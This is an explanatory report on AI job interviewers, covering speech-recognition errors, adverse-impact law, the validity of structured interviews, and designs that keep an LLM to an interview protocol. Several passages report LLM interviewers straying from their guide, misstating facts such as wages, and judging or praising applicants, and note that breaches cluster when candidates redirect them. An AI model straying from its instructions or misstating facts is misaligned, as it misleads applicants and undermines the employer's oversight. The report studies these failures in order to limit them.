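# AI job interviewers: keeping them to a structured protocol and auditing them for adverse impact

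## What an AI interviewer does and what can go wrong

An AI interviewer is a system that asks a job applicant questions by voice, video or text and responds to the answers. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, generates what the system says and in some products also scores the applicant's answers. Employers use AI interviewers mostly at the start of hiring, in place of the short call a recruiter uses to decide who gets a longer interview. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026), a feature from the American association of human resources professionals, attributes the demand to applicants using AI to send out far more applications while recruiting teams are smaller than they were a few years ago. Adoption is strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can draw thousands of applicants.

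Most employers want the system to conduct a structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and is rated on the same scale. The interview's written protocol sets out the questions and their order, the permitted follow-ups, the forbidden topics and the rating scale. An LLM can stray from the protocol because it composes each sentence anew. Even if it follows the protocol exactly, it may reject far more applicants of one race, sex or age than of another.

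### Three kinds of system

The phrase "AI interview" covers three arrangements, which differ in who asks and who judges.

In a recorded one-way interview, the applicant reads or hears a fixed question and records a video or audio answer, which software then scores. Nothing responds to the applicant, so this is not strictly an AI interviewer, but surveys often count it as one. Every applicant gets the same questions, so the risk is in the scoring. Many platforms rate facial expression and tone of voice as well as words, and Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) warn in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* that such ratings often rest on unvalidated assumptions.

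Other systems conduct the interview and leave the judgment to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes one that interviewed applicants by phone for customer service jobs in the Philippines. It followed the same question guide as the firm's human recruiters. A recruiter then reviewed the transcript, the audio and the results of a separate test, and decided whether to make an offer.

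The remaining kind both asks and scores, so an employer has to worry about both the questions and the scores. Joveo, a vendor that SHRM interviewed, promotes the ability to evaluate every qualified applicant against one rubric, where a human team would speak to only a few. Asking and judging are also harder to separate than product descriptions suggest. Many systems write a summary of the interview, and a summary that describes one applicant as confident and another as hesitant already contains a judgment, even if the system is described as only asking questions. SHRM reports a concern that hiring managers treat these summaries as decisions.

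### One answer, step by step

Suppose an applicant for a warehouse job is asked about reliability and says over the phone, "I didn't miss a shift in fifteen months." *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) explains that most spoken systems in practical use pass such an answer through a chain of separate modules. In this chain, called a cascade, speech recognition turns the sound into text, an LLM decides on a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud.

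An AI interviewer can make its first error before any word reaches the LLM. It has to decide when the applicant has finished, when to give way to an interruption, and when to keep talking through a murmured "mm-hm". *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) treats these as decisions that any spoken agent must make. Applicants who stammer or answer in a second language pause longer than most, and a system tuned to quick speakers will cut them off.

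The recognizer then transcribes the answer. If it drops one syllable and confuses two numbers, the text reads "I did miss a shift in fifty months." *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports an error of similar size in noisy test audio, where "Heat down" became "Feet down" and the language model then chose the wrong object and action.

Speech recognizers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognizers on recordings of English from the Pacific Northwest. The average rate across the four was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX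 speakers. Rates also varied widely by product. Amazon's recognizer had rates of 7% for white speakers and 9% for African American speakers, while Google's had 16% and 26%. These figures give an employer a reason to ask a vendor for a test of the recognizer in its interviewing product, but they can't replace that test because they come from general-purpose recognizers.

The LLM now receives only the text. Transcription discards how the words sounded, and early mistakes grow as they pass through later stages, a weakness that *ChipChat* (2025) lists among the known limits of cascades. Our applicant therefore hears, "Why did you miss that shift?" This is a probe, a follow-up that asks an applicant to complete or clarify an answer. The protocol may well permit the question, but it is based on something the applicant never said.

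An LLM can also make mistakes even when the text it receives has no errors. Jabarian and Henkel list drifting off topic, making fluent but false statements, and being vulnerable to applicants who read from a script or recite buzzwords. In an interview, it might misstate the wage or the hours. Adapting to an applicant may help that person, but it also makes interviews less alike. Joveo's product, for example, can rephrase a confusing question, switch languages and adjust its conversational style to put an applicant at ease.

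Speech synthesis sets the reply's pronunciation, stress and pace. It may mispronounce a name, but delay is the bigger problem, because the modules work one after another and their waiting times add up. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, counts an ordinary reply as on time if it begins between 0.2 and 2.75 seconds after the user stops speaking. One cascade built from openly available parts replied on time in 76% of its turns. Sometimes no reply comes and the conversation times out. In the Philippine deployment, the voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases.

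The recruiter receives a transcript, perhaps with a summary and a score. In our example, the transcript contains an admission of absence that the applicant never made. A scoring model will mark the applicant down for it, and a recruiter who does not play the audio cannot detect the error. Transcription errors can hurt an applicant even when the reader can guess the meaning. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in a video's subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of the speaker. The speaker's accent had no such effect in that experiment, though the artificial "American" voice may not have sounded fully American.

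Some newer systems skip the cascade and feed the audio directly to a speech model. In the tests that produced "Feet down", a speech model could often recover the intended meaning when the transcript had lost it, but the cascade could do better when the transcript was correct. The cascade also leaves written text between modules, so an auditor with the recording can find where "didn't" became "did".

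### How many applicants meet one, and how they react

Survey estimates of how common AI interviews are range from 9% to 63%. The highest comes from *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), published in May by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 active job seekers, and the 63% figure is for the 1,200 Americans among them. It reported a rise of 13 percentage points over six months. HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse* (2026) gives the same survey's figure for the United Kingdom as 47%, and Irish Tech News' *36 percent of Irish job seekers have faced an AI interview* gives the Irish figure. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reported in October on a later Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers in five countries, in which 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year.

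The low figure comes from the advisory firm Gartner, whose researcher Jamie Kohn reported that 9% of 2,901 job candidates had completed an interview with AI by the third quarter of 2025. Growth in AI interviewing cannot explain the gap, since Greenhouse's American figure was already about 50% within months of Gartner's survey. The gap more likely reflects whom each firm asked and what each counted. Greenhouse surveys people actively looking for work, and its October survey counted written or chat questions and scored video recordings as well as live conversation.

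Employers' answers also suggest a figure below 63%. In the December 2025 survey behind SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, 27% of HR professionals reported AI use in recruiting for any purpose, including scheduling and résumé sorting. The report gives the sample size as 1,908 in its main text and 1,722 in its methodology note. Large organizations use AI in HR more often than small ones and see more applicants, so the share of applicants who meet an AI interviewer can exceed the share of employers who use one. Even so, 63% seems closer to an upper bound than a middle estimate.

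In Greenhouse's American sample, 70% of the people AI had evaluated were not clearly told beforehand. Similarly, Gartner (2026) found that only 31% had known in advance that they would have an AI interview.

Many applicants say they are wary of AI interviews. Gartner (2025) found that only 26% of 2,918 candidates trusted AI to evaluate them fairly, and 38% of Greenhouse's American respondents had abandoned an application because it involved an AI interview. Among all of Gartner's candidates, 30% were open to an AI interview, compared with 61% of those who had done one. Experience may make people more open, or people who are already open may be more likely to go through with the interview. In Greenhouse's October survey, 68% to 71% of people who had tried an AI interview, depending on the format, felt that it let them show their skills, compared with 76% for their latest human interview.

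Applicants seem even more open to AI interviewers when they actually get to choose. When the Philippine firm let applicants pick their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. The procedure may have raised that figure, because anyone who did not choose in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained itself and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Among applicants assigned to the AI without a choice, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine.

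Those applicants also knew that a human recruiter would make the decision, and this probably mattered. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between imaginary hiring systems shown in pairs. Adding a human decision-maker raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10%. An independent bias audit added 7 points, the least of the procedural features. An audit works on groups and, unlike an appeal, gives an individual applicant nothing to invoke.

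Average reactions can hide the experiences of the applicants an interview serves worst. Sakib and colleagues, who analyzed 18,285 Reddit entries and interviewed 17 people, heard from neurodivergent applicants who felt shut out by one-way AI interviews. Reddit posters select themselves, so the study can't establish how common this is. Applicants' impressions also can't settle whether a system discriminates, because each applicant sees one interview and detecting the kind of discrimination an audit looks for requires comparing many. In Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), 36% of American respondents reported age bias from AI interviewers, and the same share reported it from human ones.

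### Two legal theories of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover age and disability. An applicant can bring a claim under either of two theories.

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. An AI interviewer does this if it asks women, but not men, who will look after their children during a night shift. Courts look at why the applicants were treated differently and whether it was intentional, which is hard to establish when an LLM produced the question.

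Adverse impact, which courts usually call disparate impact, is a substantially lower selection rate for one group under a rule that applies to everyone, whether or not the employer intended it. Suppose the warehouse employer asks all applicants the same six questions and advances everyone who scores above 70, but the speech recognizer makes more errors on Black applicants' answers, which lowers their scores. The employer advances 200 of 400 white applicants (50%) and 70 of 200 Black applicants (35%). The rate for Black applicants is 70% of the rate for white applicants, which is below the 80% warning threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb.

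The Supreme Court established this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs at a North Carolina power plant. Far fewer Black than white men in the state had finished high school. White employees hired before the requirement were doing the work well without a diploma. The Court held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show they are related to the job. After a 1989 decision made such cases harder to win, Congress added the theory to Title VII through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case now has three steps.

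1. The applicants identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. If they can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, they may challenge the process as a whole. That could matter for a product that asks, transcribes and scores in one sealed package.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Clear spoken English may pass this test for a call center. A score that partly reflects transcription errors would be hard to defend for a warehouse.
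3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's need with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Here they might propose a better recognizer, typed answers, or a person who listens to the recording of every rejected applicant.

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases since 2025, but the statute remains in force and applicants can still sue.

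### Why following the script is not enough

An AI interviewer can follow its protocol and still treat applicants unfairly. In the warehouse example, the system asked all six questions in order, used only permitted probes and touched no forbidden topic, but it advanced Black applicants at 0.70 times the rate of white applicants. The protocol itself can also be at fault. A question about Saturday availability will screen out applicants who keep the Sabbath, even if everyone hears it in identical words, and asking it more consistently makes it screen them out more reliably. Whether the employer may keep the question depends on the needs of the job.

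Conversely, an interviewer that departs from its protocol at random may select every group at the same rate, as a coin toss would, while collecting almost no information about who can do the work. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) make the same distinction when they write that successful task execution does not establish "employment-selection validity".

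The two checks need different records. To measure protocol adherence, the degree to which an interview matches its protocol, an auditor compares what the interviewer said with what the rules allowed. The auditor needs the audio as well as the transcript, because anything the speech recognizer misheard will also be wrong in the transcript. To test for adverse impact, the auditor needs only each applicant's group and result, not the interviews themselves.

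## Why structured interviews predict job performance better

An employer gains little by holding an AI interviewer to a protocol unless interviews that follow it identify people who do the job well. Psychologists have tested this for human interviewers by correlating interview scores with a later outcome, usually a supervisor's rating of the worker. They call this correlation criterion-related validity, where 0 means the scores are unrelated to performance and 1 means they predict it exactly. In most reviews, structured interviews have predicted performance better than unstructured ones, but researchers disagree about how much better, and the reviews cover only interviews conducted by people.

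### Building the interview

Designing a structured interview starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do and what they need in order to do it. For the warehouse job, an analyst might watch a few shifts and ask supervisors what separates good order pickers from poor ones. The analyst groups the findings into a few competencies, the skills and habits the job requires, such as reliability, attention to detail and safe work around forklifts. Each interview question assesses one competency.

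Most structured interviews use two types of question. A past-behavior question asks what the applicant did: "Tell me about a time you found a mistake in an order." A situational question asks what the applicant would do in a hypothetical case. Situational questions originally posed a dilemma, so that applicants could not easily guess the answer the employer wanted. *The Structured Employment Interview*, a research review by Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), cites one that asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and caring for ill relatives.

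In two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, past-behavior questions had a slightly higher average correlation with performance (0.31) than situational questions, which ask about hypothetical cases (0.25 and 0.26). Answers about past behavior seem to reflect mostly experience, while situational answers seem to reflect mostly job knowledge or mental ability, so researchers commonly recommend using both types.

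The employer then writes an anchored rating scale for each question. On the question about a mistaken order, an applicant might score 1 for noticing the error but shipping the order anyway, 3 for correcting it, and 5 for also tracing the cause and telling the shift lead. In a meta-analysis of 19 studies of past-behavior interviews, average validity was 0.35 for interviews with anchored scales and 0.26 for those without. Employers who write anchors may also be more careful in other ways, so the anchors may not account for the whole difference.

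### Fifteen components of structure

In 1997, Campion, Palmer and Campion published the most widely used list of what makes an interview structured. It has fifteen components, seven that govern the questions and eight that govern the rating. Levashina and colleagues asked 30 experts which group each component belongs in, and the experts agreed with the original grouping on all but the control of outside information, which they leaned toward treating as part of rating. Levashina's team also counted how often each component appeared in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010.

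| Governs | Component | What the employer does | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Job analysis | Bases the questions on a study of the job | 71% |
| Questions | Same questions | Asks every applicant the same ones | 74% |
| Questions | Limited probing | Restricts prompts and follow-ups | 27% |
| Questions | Better question types | Uses past-behavior or situational questions, for example | 78% |
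| Questions | Longer interview | Allows more time or asks more questions | 19% |
| Questions | Control of outside information | Limits what interviewers learn from other sources, such as test scores | 17% |
| Questions | Applicant's questions | Takes them only after the interview | 6% |
| Rating | Separate ratings | Rates each answer or uses several scales | 71% |
| Rating | Anchored scales | Defines scale points with examples or descriptions | 66% |
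| Rating | Notes | Has interviewers take detailed notes | 19% |
| Rating | Several interviewers | Has more than one person rate | 45% |
| Rating | Same interviewers | Uses them for every applicant | 13% |
| Rating | No discussion | Bars talk about applicants between interviews | 4% |
| Rating | Training | Trains the interviewers | 52% |
| Rating | Statistical combination | Combines ratings by formula, not by impression | 11% |

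These shares are probably too low, because researchers may not have described everything they did. Still, the average interview had only about six of the fifteen components, and nobody has established how many are enough.

Structuring the questions and structuring the ratings address different sources of error. If two applicants answer different questions, the gap between their scores may come from the questions. If they answer the same questions but an interviewer rates them on a general impression, the gap may come from a firm handshake or a shared hometown. An experiment on bias against overweight applicants suggests that employers need both kinds of structure. Structuring only the questions reduced the bias, and structuring the rating as well eliminated it. When an AI interviewer asks the questions but a recruiter judges the transcripts on overall impression, only the questions are structured.

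### What limits on probes gain and lose

Campion and colleagues distinguished four levels of control over probes, or follow-up questions. The strictest allows none, the next allows a limited or planned set, the third lets interviewers probe freely, and the loosest gives no guidance. Levashina and colleagues reviewed recent experiments and field studies that described their rule on probing, and found that eight articles used the strictest level, eight used limited or planned probes, and one used free probing. The research therefore offers little support for an AI interviewer that improvises its follow-up questions.

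Limiting probes makes ratings more consistent. In a 1969 study, interviewers agreed more closely about applicants when they were not allowed to probe. But the limit disadvantages applicants who are shy or brief. Someone who answers the question about a mistaken order with "I just fixed it" may have done everything required for five points, but without a probe the interviewer won't find out.

Probing increased faking on both types of question when Levashina and Campion tested it in 2007. Applicants said afterward that they could tell from the probes which kinds of answers mattered. People who have never faced a situation may also make one up when pressed. Probes that ask for checkable details, such as the size of a team, may work better against faking, but this was still a hypothesis when the review appeared.

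Until there is better evidence, the reviewers advise using planned, neutral probes in the same way for every applicant, and only when an answer is clearly deficient or off track or the applicant is shy. The rule for when to probe is then the same for everyone, but the number of probes can differ.

### How well interviews predict performance

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 106 correlations between structured interview ratings and job performance, covering 12,847 people, and 39 for unstructured interviews, covering 9,330. The average observed correlation was 0.24 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones.

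These figures understate validity because supervisors' ratings measure performance imperfectly. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which the researchers put at 0.60. This raises the correlation for structured interviews from 0.24 to 0.31. A second correction, for range restriction, raised the estimates to 0.44 for structured and 0.33 for unstructured interviews. The advantage of structured interviews over casual conversations may be larger than this difference, because even the unstructured interviews in the studies had to end in a numerical rating, and most real ones do not.

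Huffcutt and Arthur (1994) sorted interviews into four levels by how far the employer had standardized the questions and scoring. Corrected validity rose from 0.20 at the lowest level to 0.35 at the second and 0.56 at the third, but only to 0.57 at the fourth. Huffcutt (1992) found that validity first rose and then fell as standardization increased. The highest level of standardization may therefore add nothing to prediction, although it may still help an employer treat applicants alike.

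The most commonly cited correlations with job performance are 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. They took both from the McDaniel data, using only studies in which supervisors rated workers purely for research. That left 36 correlations for structured interviews but only 9, covering 531 people, for unstructured ones. In studies that used ordinary company appraisals, unstructured interviews did slightly better, at 0.41 against 0.37. McDaniel and colleagues consider the research ratings more accurate, since office politics and leniency affect appraisals, but the advantage of structured interviews is less secure than the popular figures suggest because it depends on using those ratings.

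The most influential recent estimate is lower. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which explains and updates the team's 2022 estimates, puts structured interviews at 0.42 and unstructured ones at 0.19. Structured interviews still moved to the top of the team's ranking of selection methods, because the estimate for tests of general mental ability fell further, from 0.51 to 0.31. A later analysis of only studies from this century put those tests at 0.23.

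If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means an applicant in the top half of interview scores has about a 64% chance of being in the top half of performers. At a validity of 0.19 the chance is 56%, and at 0 it is 50%.

Validity also varies widely around the average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of structured interviews have validities between 0.18 and 0.66. They suspect that part of this spread comes from differences in how well the interviews were designed, in the jobs, and in how studies measured performance. An employer can't assume that an interview reaches the average just because it is called structured.

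### Why the estimate fell

The drop from 0.51 to 0.42 comes partly from newer data and partly from a dispute over range restriction. An employer can observe job performance only for people it hired. If it hired those with high interview scores, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. A common correction is

r_c = uR / √(1 + (u² − 1)R²)

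Here R is the observed correlation, r_c is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. With R = 0.30 and u = 1.3, the numerator is 0.39 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.69 × 0.09), or about 1.03, so r_c is about 0.38.

McDaniel and colleagues found usable figures on range restriction in only 14 cases. On average, the hired group's standard deviation was 0.68 times the applicants', so u was about 1.47. Applying the formula to their 0.31 gives 0.43, close to the 0.44 they published, so most of the increase from 0.31 to 0.44 depends on those 14 cases.

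Sackett and colleagues argue that such corrections are too large for most studies. The figures for u come from predictive studies, in which researchers score applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent: researchers interview current employees, whose performance they can already measure. The company hired those employees by other means, so the range of their scores on the new interview is usually not much restricted.

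Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30 in each of ten studies, but range restriction (u = 1.3) affects only two of them. Correcting those two gives an average correlation of 0.32, while correcting all ten gives 0.38.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but only under unusual conditions. The original hiring method must correlate above about 0.70 with the new interview, and the company must have hired no more than about one applicant in ten.

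*Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013), an earlier reanalysis, used the McDaniel data and estimated the same validity, 0.56, for structured and unstructured interviews. It corrected for indirect range restriction, which arises when employers select on something other than the interview score alone. This correction raises estimates most for unreliable measures, and unstructured interviews are less reliable than structured ones. After a further adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished because their results were weak, the structured estimate fell to 0.45 and the unstructured one stayed at 0.56, although the margins of error overlapped.

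However, their correction applies the same 0.68 ratio to every study, although by their own count an average of 73% of the correlations came from concurrent studies or from interviews in which the interviewer could see other test scores. Sackett and colleagues' objection therefore applies to much of this data. The estimates also depend on which studies are included. *Moving Forward Indirectly* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2014) also corrected for indirect range restriction, but in a different set of 92 correlations. It found that validity rose steeply with structure, from 0.20 at the lowest level to 0.46 and 0.71 at the next two.

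The most defensible estimate of average validity for structured interviews is 0.42. It is cautious because Sackett and colleagues prefer to leave out a correction when they lack good data for it. Estimates for unstructured interviews range from 0.19 to 0.56, too widely to support a precise claim about how much structure adds.

### Score differences between racial groups

Sackett and colleagues report that white people score, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black people on structured interviews. The gap is 0.32 on unstructured interviews and 0.79 on tests of general mental ability. An earlier meta-analysis of 31 studies found a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation for both Black and Hispanic applicants across all interviews.

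Even a small gap can produce a large difference in selection rates when an employer advances few people. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, an employer that advances the top half of white applicants would advance about 41% of Black applicants when the gap is 0.23, or 0.82 times the white rate. With the mental ability test, the ratio would be 0.43. If the employer advances only the top fifth of white applicants, the ratios drop to 0.71 for the interview and 0.26 for the test. A structured interview can therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold even when its ratio is much higher than a test's.

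Levashina and colleagues pooled studies of structured interviews published after 1996 and found that the racial gap was practically zero, compared with 0.20 in older studies. In more of the older studies, interviewers rated applicants once at the end instead of after each answer, which may have allowed more bias. The newer result comes from only five studies, and nearly all of the 121,044 people in them were in large field studies.

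Evidence on disability is much thinner. The studies in the review all took place in laboratories, where students typically watched recordings of actors playing disabled applicants.

### Content and criterion-related validation

An employer whose interview has adverse impact needs evidence that the interview is job-related. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe what evidence is acceptable. They recognize three kinds of validation study. Employers rarely use one of these, construct validation, which has to show both that a procedure measures an underlying trait and that the trait matters for the job.

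Content validation shows that the interview samples important parts of the job. The employer uses the job analysis to link each question to work that employees do. Asking an experienced picker how to check an order against a packing list fits this approach well. Under the Guidelines, content evidence alone can't support a score for a broad trait such as personality, leadership or common sense, or for a skill that workers will learn after being hired. A vendor whose product rates "conscientiousness" therefore needs another kind of evidence. An employer that ranks applicants by score, instead of setting a minimum, must also show that higher scores are likely to mean better performance.

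Criterion-related validation shows that scores are statistically related to a measure of job performance. The Guidelines ordinarily require a relationship that would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. They let an employer use a study done elsewhere if the two jobs involve substantially the same major tasks, but they also call for evidence on whether the procedure is fair to different groups. A vendor's reputation, marketing material and customer testimonials do not count as evidence of validity.

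### What carries over to an AI interviewer

None of the validity figures above comes from an AI interviewer, so a vendor that quotes 0.42 for its product is quoting a result for a different procedure. Levashina and colleagues define an interview as one or more people questioning another person. McDaniel and colleagues excluded studies based on written answers and studies whose raters had not conducted the interview themselves. A recruiter who reads an AI interviewer's transcripts is in the same position as those raters. Sackett and colleagues limited their work to older methods and were still waiting for a body of evidence on AI tools.

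The work done before the interview carries over best to AI interviewers. A job analysis remains just as sound when software asks the questions, and so does the link between each question and the job, as long as the system asks the questions as written. This preparation may account for much of why interviews work. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on the new estimates, argues that structured interviews predict well partly because they measure the same skills that supervisors later rate, and that this match is much more likely when designers start from a job analysis.

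An AI interviewer can also easily keep a full record, interview every applicant, avoid discussing applicants between interviews and combine ratings by formula, all components of structure that human interviewers seldom use. Huffcutt found higher validity when the same interviewers saw every applicant and when a formula combined the ratings. But applicants will not all have the same interviewer if the vendor updates the model halfway through a hiring campaign. Scoring an answer three times with one model is also a poor substitute for three interviewers, because the runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

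More consistent scoring could improve prediction by a limited amount. McDaniel and colleagues report that ratings by interviewers who watched the same interview correlated at 0.81 on average, while ratings from two separate interviews of the same person correlated at only 0.52. They infer that disagreement between raters accounts for 19% of the variation in scores, and changes in applicants' answers between interviews account for 29%. Software that scored with perfect consistency would remove only the 19%. If it measured the same qualities as the human raters, the stable 52% would make up about 64% of the remaining variation, so reliability would rise from 0.52 to about 0.64 and validity would rise by about 11%. The gain would be smaller for structured interviews, whose raters already agree more.

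We need new evidence on how valid an AI scorer's ratings are and how large its racial gaps are. The older studies don't establish either, because human interviewers heard applicants directly, whereas an AI scorer may work from a faulty transcript. Applicants may also answer a machine differently. And Sackett and colleagues can't tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones, which is a serious gap because employers use AI interviewers most in frontline and early-career hiring.

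The Philippine customer service experiment comes closest to a direct test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 18% more likely to start the job than those interviewed by human recruiters, and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Among those who started, then, about the same share in each group stayed for the first month. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can collect useful information for a recruiter. It does not give a validity coefficient, and it can't support scores that an AI assigns, because human recruiters made the decisions.

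An employer can run a validation study without waiting years for results. Sackett and colleagues suggest giving the interview to current employees, whose performance is already known, and to applicants, without using the applicants' scores to hire. Comparing the spread of scores in the two groups gives a local figure for u. If the interview's true validity is 0.42 and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the study needs about 70 employees for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. If the true validity is 0.18, the study needs about 400 employees. Few warehouses employ that many people in one job, so a vendor that serves many similar employers is often better placed to do the study.

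## Building an AI interviewer that keeps to its questions

A validation study applies only to the interview the employer tested. If the system later adds questions or words them differently, the employer can no longer rely on the result. How far the system can drift from the tested interview depends mostly on whether designers write all of its speech in advance, most of it or almost none. The choice matters most when an answer is incomplete, as when the warehouse applicant says of the mistaken order, "I just fixed it."

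### A fixed script with no follow-ups

The software plays a question, records the answer until the applicant stops or the time runs out, and then plays the next question. It asks no follow-up questions, so a vague answer such as "I just fixed it" goes to the scorer unchanged. No LLM chooses the wording, so every applicant hears the same questions in the same order. The remaining differences between interviews come from the applicants themselves and from the speech software, which may cut off one applicant and not another.

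When an AI interviewer doesn't ask follow-up questions, applicants who give brief answers lose the most, as they do with human interviewers who aren't allowed to probe, while applicants who have had interview coaching give full answers without prompting. Fixed questions are also easy to prepare for. Sakib and colleagues quote a Reddit poster who described answering a stock teamwork question as "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases".

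### A controller with approved probes

In this design an ordinary program, the controller, holds the question list and decides what comes next. The LLM does only narrow tasks. A single question runs like this:

1. The controller speaks the core question, either word for word or after the LLM has adapted the phrasing.
2. The LLM reads the transcribed answer and picks one label from a short list, such as "complete", "no action described" or "off topic".
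3. The controller looks up the approved reply for that label. "I just fixed it" would get "no action described", and the applicant would hear, "What did you do, step by step?"
4. The LLM labels the new answer. The controller moves on once the answer is complete or the applicant has had the permitted number of probes.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform for social research that works in much this way. Researchers can have it ask each main question exactly as written, which skips the step where an LLM rewords it. Separate LLM calls answer yes-or-no questions about whether the person has already covered the next question, has refused to answer, or has had enough follow-ups. The platform is looser than a hiring protocol should be, because its LLM treats the researcher's probes as examples and may write new ones. *Can AI interview?* (2026),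 on a system of the same design, explains that confining the LLM to probes keeps the interview tied to questions the researcher can justify. An employer has even more reason to do this, because it may have to justify its questions in court.

Even with approved wording, the LLM may label one vague answer complete and another incomplete, so only one applicant gets a probe. If it is also allowed to rephrase the questions, some applicants may hear an easier version. The system in *Can AI interview?* ran its yes-or-no checks at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely output, and its probes at 0.7, which lets the wording vary. A hiring controller should also use temperature 0 for its labels, although consistent labels can still be wrong.

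The number of follow-up questions needs a hard limit too. *PolyInterview* (2026), a platform for practicing job interviews, allows at most one, two or three, depending on the interviewer persona, and moves on earlier if the answer is clear enough or time runs out. In real hiring, the limit should be the same for every applicant.

An AI interviewer limited to approved probes can ask for a missing action or result, but it can't follow up on an unexpected detail, such as a candidate's remark that a new scanner had caused a mistake.

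### A single LLM with the whole guide

The employer can instead put the whole guide into the LLM's instructions and let the model write every turn. If an applicant says "I just fixed it," the model might ask a good follow-up question, or it might praise the applicant, suggest what a fuller answer would contain, or go on to the next question. InterviewBot, the research system in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), treats the outline as a scaffold and writes follow-ups during the conversation. When participants start to repeat themselves, it moves on or tries a different angle.

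The wording, order, number and difficulty of questions can all vary under this design, sometimes on purpose. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts participants into four levels of expertise and adjusts its questions to match. Novices were asked about the benefits and drawbacks of AI tools, while experts had to describe a data security risk and how they would reduce it. That may suit research on a mixed group, but an employer using it would be comparing applicants' scores on different tests.

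An employer that rents its model may not be able to keep using the same one. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), the researchers interviewed one group with DeepSeek-R1 and the next with DeepSeek-V4 because the company had withdrawn R1 in between.

Written instructions do not guarantee good follow-ups. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues gave GPT-4 and student interviewers the same questionnaire on politics and the same rules for good interviewing. Human coders counted an average of 72 rule breaches per interview across five AI interviews, and 64 across six human ones. The AI committed 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer. It also sometimes judged answers, telling one participant that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". The sample is tiny and the model dates from April 2024,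 so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting lesson is that small changes to the instructions may spoil an AI interviewer's follow-ups. The same interviewer had asked suitable ones in the team's own tests, and the researchers suspect that such changes made it worse.

*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in customized versions of ChatGPT that were given interview guides. Of 66 participants, 19 complained of generic questions and 18 of too little depth, although most liked the experience overall. Job applicants are also more likely than research volunteers to lead the interviewer away from its instructions. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs as job interviewers on simulated candidates and found that breaches clustered where the candidate redirected the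 conversation.

### Does a controller improve adherence?

Two studies of simulated customer service disagree on whether LLMs follow a procedure better when they get it one step at a time. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) scored LLMs from 0 to 1 on whether they carried out the required steps in the right order with the right details. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when a controller fed it one step at a time and 0.56 when it had the whole procedure in its instructions. The controller made no difference when conversations went to plan (both versions scored 0.87), but it helped when a software tool failed (0.86 against 0.51) or the customer left out information (0.53 against 0.31).

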